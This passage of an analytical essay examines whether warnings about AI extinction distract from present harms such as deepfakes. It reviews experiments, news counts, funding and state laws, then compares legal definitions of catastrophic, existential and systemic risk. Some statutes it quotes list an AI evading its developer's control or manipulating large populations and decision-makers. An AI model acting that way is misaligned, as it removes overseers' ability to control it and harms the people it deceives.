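For each effect in the first step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims are largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from an AI system's training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned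 in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors ignored a basic rule of safety. Under this rule, which Price (2024) states in *Big bang, low bar*, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths shows why. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and even a one in ten million chance amounts to 800.

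Price takes the second of these probabilities from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could destroy the species.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, the shuttle exploded and all seven crew members died. The engineers couldn't prove that the seals would fail, but Price thinks they shouldn't have had to. Wrongly ignoring the warning would do far more harm than wrongly heeding it, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted to launch. He makes the same argument about AI, where many leading scientists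 have warned of the danger and Nature dismissed the warning without comparable expertise.

One objection is that this rule would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point in general but says experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The median in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Such estimates are unreliable, but even if that one were 50 times too high, the true figure would be one in a thousand, which is still ten thousand times Price's limit.

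This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is too speculative to discuss at all, but it doesn't show that discussing extinction has no drawbacks. A critic could accept Price's rule and still object if legislators spent all their hearings on extinction and none on deepfake pornography. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited. He recommends that the same community of researchers work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because decisions about AI now may limit what people can do later. Experiments can test whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other.

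### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

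They assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, another on its immediate risks and the third on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes.

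In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi measured views of AI's capability by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They realised that this might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows the average effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

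| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

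The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven figures in the bottom four rows are also increases, although only one is clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those rows should show decreases.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The distraction hypothesis predicts this result, and without the correction it would be clearly significant. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold one would expect three or four of the tests to look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, the p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such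 a result, was 0.051, just above the threshold.

The third experiment was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement, whereas the second used one statement per category. It found an increase of 0.11. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of 0.42 looks very unlikely for Americans, though a smaller fall is still possible. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't repeat the test in Britain. It would be worth checking whether the fall came from the British participants.

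The control group read nothing, so the experiments show whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about present harms below its usual level. In real life, someone who reads five articles about extinction may have skipped five about deepfakes and missed the information in them. Comparing the participants who read about extinction with those who read about immediate risks would measure that loss.

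Hoes and Gilardi also looked at which ratings rise and fall together. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, so people's answers reflected two distinct attitudes. Hoes and Gilardi count misinformation as an immediate risk, along with bias and job losses. This agrees with the 2023 survey in which ratings of deepfake campaigns and of extinction formed different clusters.

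Participants in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks and of AI's benefits. These ratings are hard to take at face value because, as in the 2023 survey, the scale had too little room at the top to show how much worse people think extinction would be. The scale could still detect whether participants came to see immediate harms as less serious, which is what the experiments had to measure.

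### Messages that prompt action

Ratings are also limited as a test of distraction because participants can raise all of them at once. A choice between messages forces people to favour one concern over another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, gave 1,063 Americans such a choice in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand stronger policies on AI, including policies against existential risk.

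The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last with most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth.

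The test measured which messages people preferred, but didn't ask them to take any action, such as signing something. Preference may not lead to action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The method also gives only relative scores, so the theme that came last could still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one weak message can greatly lower a theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

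Deepfakes and misinformation were not among the six themes, so the test doesn't show whether they would mobilise people better than extinction does. It does suggest that extinction isn't especially effective at capturing the public's attention, which makes it less plausible that it could crowd out everything else. Trippenbach and colleagues found the same in internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news reports about young people who had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots.

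They advise campaigners to build support for measures that would also reduce the risk of extinction by talking about jobs and children, which is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis.

A longer presentation can have more effect than a single message, at least on people who come to hear it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, about half of those who attended, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

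The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who had previously heard little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate, and none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs.

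The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question also required them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the audience's wish to please the speaker who had just made them. The survey's main gap as a test of the distraction hypothesis is that it had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether people who left more afraid of extinction were less worried about deepfakes than before, more worried, or neither.

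### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

All these studies measured what individuals thought or preferred at the time, often within minutes of reading or hearing something. Critics such as Hanna and Bender are at least as worried about institutions. An editor with room for one article on AI, or a committee with one free afternoon, has to leave some risks out even if everyone cares about all of them.

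The available counts of news articles don't suggest that extinction has taken over. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024:

| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
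| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares total more than 100% because an article can mention several harms. Deepfakes could fall under at least three headings, depending on whether they were used to mislead voters, tamper with evidence or sexualise someone. Deception and manipulation, part of the societal category, appeared in 18.5% of articles, over two and a half times the share for existential risk. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about 1,200 articles out of more than 16,000.

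This figure depends on how researchers define the categories. The language model also put about 15% of a test sample into clearly wrong categories, and only articles that were free to read were included. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses different categories, none specifically for existential risk. The closest category, which combines dangerous AI capabilities with ordinary failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0% of American articles, while misinformation appeared in 19.5%.

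Totals also can't show whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction grew. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish media, is more useful because it examined trends. It sorted articles by whether they emphasised concrete near-term risks or hypothetical and existential ones, and found a growing emphasis on near-term risks from 2022 onwards. The distraction hypothesis would predict the opposite. But ChatGPT gave journalists many more present harms to write about, which could have hidden some distraction.

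There is less evidence about funders. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, after extinction had become a major topic, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These examples count against a sudden loss of funding, but there are only a few of them, and foundations can take a long time to change their priorities.

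American state legislators have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophic ones. According to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, states enacted 144 AI laws that year, 67 of them on deepfakes. Only California and New York passed major safety laws for the most advanced models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, while the only new provision on the most advanced models was a narrow whistleblower protection in Connecticut.

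The number of laws is only a rough guide to attention, since one contested bill on advanced models may take up more of a legislature's time than ten popular bills on deepfakes. Brennen describes a near-total collapse in 2026 of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, including the weakening of Colorado's law. Discrimination is one of the harms that critics say talk of extinction pushes aside. But Brennen links the changing mix of state laws partly to pressure from the Trump administration, which threatened action against states with "onerous" AI laws but exempted child safety.

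The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the hypothesis, because a summit's agenda is fixed in length. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with misinformation and bias. Swoboda and colleagues find this unsurprising, since climate summits likewise focus on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The summit's focus may also have drawn attention to the subjects it left out, which Kamala Harris raised in a speech in London on its first day.

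Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, used to accept the argument that talk of extinction distracts from other concerns, but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks such talk has distracted neither individuals in their opinions nor the groups that lobby governments. In his view, campaigners against extinction and campaigners against present harms have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

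That fits the evidence so far, but none of the counts can be compared with what would have happened without the debate about extinction. The 67 laws on deepfakes that legislators passed in 2025 are a sign of distraction if they would otherwise have passed 90, but if they would have passed only 50, the debate helped. Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning local newspapers or legislators to receive a briefing on either extinction or an unrelated subject, then counting their articles or bills on deepfakes over the following year.

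### Testing the word itself

None of these experiments varied the word "existential" while keeping everything else the same. Hoes and Gilardi changed the whole content of the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared different themes, so their results can't show what happens when a politician calls deepfakes an existential threat rather than just a grave one.

In a suitable experiment, all participants would read the same short article about deepfakes, except for one phrase. Half would read that deepfakes are "an existential threat" and half that they are "a grave threat". Within each half, a third would see "to democracy" after the phrase, a third "to humanity", and a third nothing, making six versions of the article.

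Participants would first say what they thought the writer was claiming, for example that democracy could end, that humanity could die out, or only that the problem was serious. This would show whether people assume something specific is under threat when the writer doesn't say what, and what they assume it is. Participants would then rate their concern about deepfakes and about extinction. Finally, they would divide a real $10 between a charity for victims of deepfake abuse, a charity that works to prevent human extinction, and themselves. Unlike the ratings, the three amounts couldn't all go up together, and letting participants keep money would show whether a gain for one charity came at the other's expense.

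A single word would probably have less effect than five headlines, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two versions on a five-point scale, where answers typically have a standard deviation of about 1. The number of people they would need for each version is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

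where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Six versions would require about 9,400 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments. The researchers should also contact participants again a few weeks later, since a word that changes an answer for five minutes may have no effect on how anyone votes or gives.

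## How laws and policy documents draw the line

Politicians use the word "existential" about AI far more often in speeches than in laws. Most laws and bills on dangerous AI define the danger by deaths, financial damage or what a system can do, and most deepfake laws describe the fake itself. A theory from international relations offers one explanation of what speakers hope to gain by using the word.

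### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde tried to explain how a subject such as migration or pollution becomes a matter of security. They called the process securitisation. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe how it typically goes:

1. Someone with influence, such as a politician or a pressure group, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", which could be a state, a people or humanity.
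2. The speaker says the danger is too urgent for ordinary politics and asks for emergency measures.
3. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts both the threat and the measures.
4. The government can then do things it normally couldn't, such as act in secret or bypass the usual debates.

The first two steps are only a "securitising move", which fails if the audience isn't convinced.

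The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Wæver argued that officials who call something a security problem are likewise claiming a right to use any means necessary to stop it. "Existential threat" can therefore also mean a threat that requires extraordinary measures, which *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* distinguishes from one that endangers the future of all humanity. A speaker could use the term to call for extraordinary measures without believing that humanity's future is in danger.

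Securitisation theorists study what follows when people believe in a threat, rather than whether the threat is real. Most of them think the results are bad for democracy because an emergency leaves less room for argument. In 1995 Wæver also warned that if the state kept adding things to secure, security would eventually cover "the whole social and political agenda". Kamala Harris's list in London, which ran from threats to humanity to one man's loss of his health plan, may resemble the expansion he feared, but she completed only the first step in the theory's terms because she asked for ordinary regulation rather than emergency powers.

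Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 texts about AI by American government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. They separated threat-based language, which presents a direct danger and justifies exceptional measures, from risk-based language, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions. They then labelled passages by theme:

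| Text | Passages labelled "militarization" | Passages labelled "regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, interim report, 2019 | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| Joe Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 1.60% | 20.32% |

Some of this difference is unsurprising, because Congress set up the commission to study national security. Their classification of two statements by scientists is more relevant to the meaning of "existential". They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as threat-based, although it uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential". They class a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based because the scientists ask for research and international governance, even though the statement includes the phrase "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". The first classification is debatable, since making something a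 "global priority" need not involve emergency powers. But they are right to look at what a speaker wants done, because readers can't infer that from the word "existential" alone.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also point out that governments can regulate AI without treating it as an emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers have to report on theirs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably have to securitise AI, or treat it as an emergency, before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability level. Bernie Sanders proposes something close to that kind of control.

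### Sanders declares an emergency

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the US Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded "immediate and bold action from Congress". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could escape human control and "threaten the very existence of humanity". He also called it an "unprecedented threat" to the economy, privacy, children's well-being and democratic institutions, but he spoke of survival only when referring to humanity. Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (2026) reports that he supported the claim with warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several people in the industry.

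The speech fits the theory's first two steps almost perfectly. Sanders said humanity faced an urgent threat and asked for two exceptional measures, a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to the theory, these measures become possible if his audience accepts the claim.

Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only the president can formally declare a national emergency, that no vote followed Sanders's speech, and that his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers, but Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax, could veto it.

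The theory allows for moves that fail, so none of this refutes it. But success is hard to define. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, report that the theory's founders never made clear how to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but secured a vote in Parliament, and that vote let the government act.

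Sanders may have the opposite problem. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which most Americans already saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity, though this doesn't mean they support a ban. Lawmakers have not accepted his measures. If the Senate passes the pause in 2027, it will be worth checking whether the senators who changed their minds cite human survival, jobs, or the data centres that many voters oppose.

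Some of Sanders's argument doesn't fit the theory. He compared AI companies with a toy manufacturer whose toys injure children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, complained that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Health inspectors routinely close restaurants without anyone declaring an emergency. Sanders was therefore asking for exceptional treatment of AI while also complaining that it didn't yet face ordinary regulation.

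A speech can also matter without changing the law. In December 2010 Sanders spoke for more than eight and a half hours against a tax deal. Congress passed the deal anyway, but the speech made him a national figure. When he announced the AI bill in September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the bill went nowhere, it showed he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

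### The American law that defines existential risk

Congress put existential risk into law in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than the philosophers' strict sense because it leaves out lasting losses that people would survive, such as a permanent world dictatorship. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

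The Act then defines a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", much more loosely, as threats that may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Under this definition, the failure of critical infrastructure is enough on its own. A power cut that lasted for weeks in one country could qualify even if nobody thought it might end humanity.

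An earlier version of the bill, published by govinfo, the US government's document service, had a stricter third definition, which required either human extinction or significant harm to, or destruction of, human civilisation "at the global scale". The final definition mentions neither extinction nor a global scale, but it keeps the same examples, which include nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. The statute therefore contains both the strict and loose senses, a few lines apart.

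The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment for the research organisation RAND and distinguished catastrophic from existential risk much as the Act's first two definitions do. Legislators accepted that human extinction was a proper subject for government, but they required only a routine study, and no emergency measures followed.

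### Counting deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It requires them to report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The definition has two parts. First, the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Second, the harm must come about in one of these ways:

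- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as California's threshold for catastrophic risk requires. Surveys of experts have also used much higher thresholds than California's, of a million deaths or more, so a statement such as "AI poses a catastrophic risk" means very little unless the speaker says how many deaths would count as catastrophic.

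New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed with her to bring it closer to California's law. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, since harm to 51 people is hardly more catastrophic than harm to 50, but the laws include numbers so that companies know which dangers to test for.

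California's definition could cover some deepfake fraud. Theft includes theft by deception, so an AI system that used fake video calls to defraud companies on its own could qualify if it took more than $1 billion in one incident. That is more than 40 times what the engineering firm Arup lost in 2024 to a fraud run by people.

### Systemic risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a threat to people's rights alone can qualify.

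The Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It classes systems designed to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing and record-keeping. Its preamble lists disinformation among the possible systemic risks.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties on systemic risk. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A system that could persuade millions of people not to vote would fit this definition, and one that could deceive a president during a nuclear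 alarm might too.

The code therefore puts mass manipulation on the same short list of four risks as biological weapons, without saying that either could end humanity. Its longer list of risks for developers to consider includes false content, intimate images made without consent, and threats to economic security. Mass unemployment could count as a threat to economic security, but developers don't have to assess it in every case, as they do the four risks on the short list.

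### Declarations, reports and a proposed ban

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, doesn't contain the word "existential". The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI making disinformation worse, and they also mentioned AI's ability to generate deceptive content. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the summit as convened to address existential risks, but the text the governments agreed on was broader.

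At the same summit, governments agreed to support a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition sorts risks by how they arise:

| Category | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
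| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, risks to human autonomy |

Deepfakes are in the same category as biological weapons because both involve people deliberately using AI to cause harm, and the category is not based on how severe the harm is. "Systemic" also has a different meaning here than in European law, which treats weapons and loss of control as systemic risks and job loss as a marginal case at most.

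Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is stricter than any of these texts in what it would forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

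Neither definition mentions extinction or a number of deaths. The bill would ban a system for what it can do, before it has harmed anyone, which makes sense for an irreversible catastrophe. But the first definition could cover useful systems that threaten nobody, and companies would argue about whether models already on sale meet it. The second definition shifts from humanity to one government. The fall of the US government would be a disaster for Americans, but governments have fallen before without humanity losing control of the planet.

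| Text | Main term | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm | Not defined |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systemic risk | Wide impact on the market, safety, rights or society |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, by listed routes |
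| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Critical harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, by listed routes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in 2026 | Artificial superintelligence | What the system can do |

### Laws on deepfakes

Legislators have regulated deepfakes without claiming that they threaten humanity, and usually without requiring a minimum number of victims. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, which can be "psychological, financial, or reputational". Offenders face up to two years in prison. The Act sets different conditions for images of children, with a maximum sentence of three years. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of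 Representatives passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

The Act's definition covers a forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture, so an obviously fake image can humiliate someone and still not be covered.

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws allow political deepfakes that carry a notice, although a few prohibit some fakes even with one. Texas's 2019 law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be "created with the intent to deceive", so the Paxton campaign could have argued that nobody was meant to believe James Talarico had used a crayon on a Bible. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech. Publishers of sexual deepfakes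 have a weaker free speech defence, since a fake nude of a private citizen contributes nothing to public debate.

The European Union has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day of Sanders's speech. According to the National Law Review, it extends to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and legislators added it to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including those that employers use to hire and dismiss people, until December 2027.

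### Three cases under the definitions

The differences are easier to see with three invented cases:

- A man makes a realistic nude deepfake of a former colleague and posts it on a social network.
- A campaign consultant publishes a fake video of a candidate admitting to bribery, ten days before a close election in Texas.
- An insurance company replaces 20,000 claims staff with AI systems.

| Text | Sexual deepfake | Election fake | Mass layoff |
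|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, "existential risk" | No | No | No |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | No | Only if the AI meets the definition |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Within its scope | Within its scope | Within its scope |
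| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | No | No |
| Texas election law | No | Yes, if meant to deceive | No |
| EU nudification ban | Yes, the tool | No | No |

In the United States, the man who posted the nude deepfake could go to prison, and his victim could have the picture removed. The laws that help her are the ones that don't use the word "existential". Even if she killed herself, as Elijah Heacock did after blackmailers threatened him, one death would be far below California's threshold. In Europe, one image isn't a systemic risk, but a model's ability to produce millions of them might be, as the large number of pictures from Grok suggests.

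How the law treats the election fake depends much more on details. If the consultant had made a sound recording instead, like the one in Slovakia, the Texas law wouldn't apply, because it covers only video. In Europe, the AI Act would require the consultant to disclose that the video was a deepfake. Someone who made the same video privately as a hobby would have no such duty under the Act, even if it reached as many voters.

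The layoff causes the largest financial loss of the three cases. If the staff earned $60,000 a year on average, they would lose $1.2 billion in annual wages, more than the threshold in SB 53. But that threshold applies to property damage or loss, and the harm must involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from human control. A lawful layoff involves none of these, so changing the threshold would not bring it under the law. Ordinary labour law does apply, and it generally requires a large American employer to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whether it replaces them with AI or moves the work abroad.

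Sanders and Casar's bill might affect the layoff more than any law on jobs. It would ban AI systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which would probably include a system that could take over almost any office job. A system that handled only insurance claims would probably be legal. The bill could prevent the almost complete replacement of human labour that worries Kulveit and colleagues, but it would do little to protect the claims staff's jobs.

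### How much the wording mattered

California offers the closest thing to a comparison. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say SB 1047 was framed in a "distinctly alarmist" way around existential risk, and they report critics' complaint that such bills steer debate away from immediate harms. But the bill's legal test was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later.

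SB 53's term "catastrophic risk" sounds at least as alarming as SB 1047's "critical harm", but the two bills' obligations were very different. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. Newsom had also objected that SB 1047 focused on a model's size and cost instead of how people used it. Other things changed that year too, including advice from an expert group he had appointed, but the bills' contents explain their different outcomes better than their vocabulary does.

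There is some evidence that talk of extinction helped put AI on the agenda. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the warning can't explain why the law exists. It might have influenced the rules on systemic risk that negotiators agreed on in December 2023, though those rules were much broader than the warning. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) similarly argues that securitisation theory can explain how AI reached the security agenda but offers limited insight into what different governments then do.

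Using "existential" loosely can bring in people whom a debate about extinction would leave out. Harris's speech did this for the woman threatened with deepfakes. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), took the same approach. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress protects working families, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" from AI, so a union member and someone afraid of extinction could both support it.

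When an agenda is broad, disagreement about one issue can delay action on the others. Under the data centre bill, construction could not resume until Congress had dealt with all of these dangers, and legislators who agreed about extinction might spend years arguing about wages. A broad definition can also let officials focus on the threats that are easier to address. An agency that has to plan for "global catastrophic and existential threats" could spend most of its effort on power cuts, because the third definition includes the failure of critical infrastructure and emergency planners already know how to prepare for it.

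Strict definitions make legal requirements easier to test. SB 53 requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Engineers can test for that, but they couldn't test whether the model was an existential threat to a family. A narrow law may also be easier to pass, since its opponents have fewer clauses to object to.

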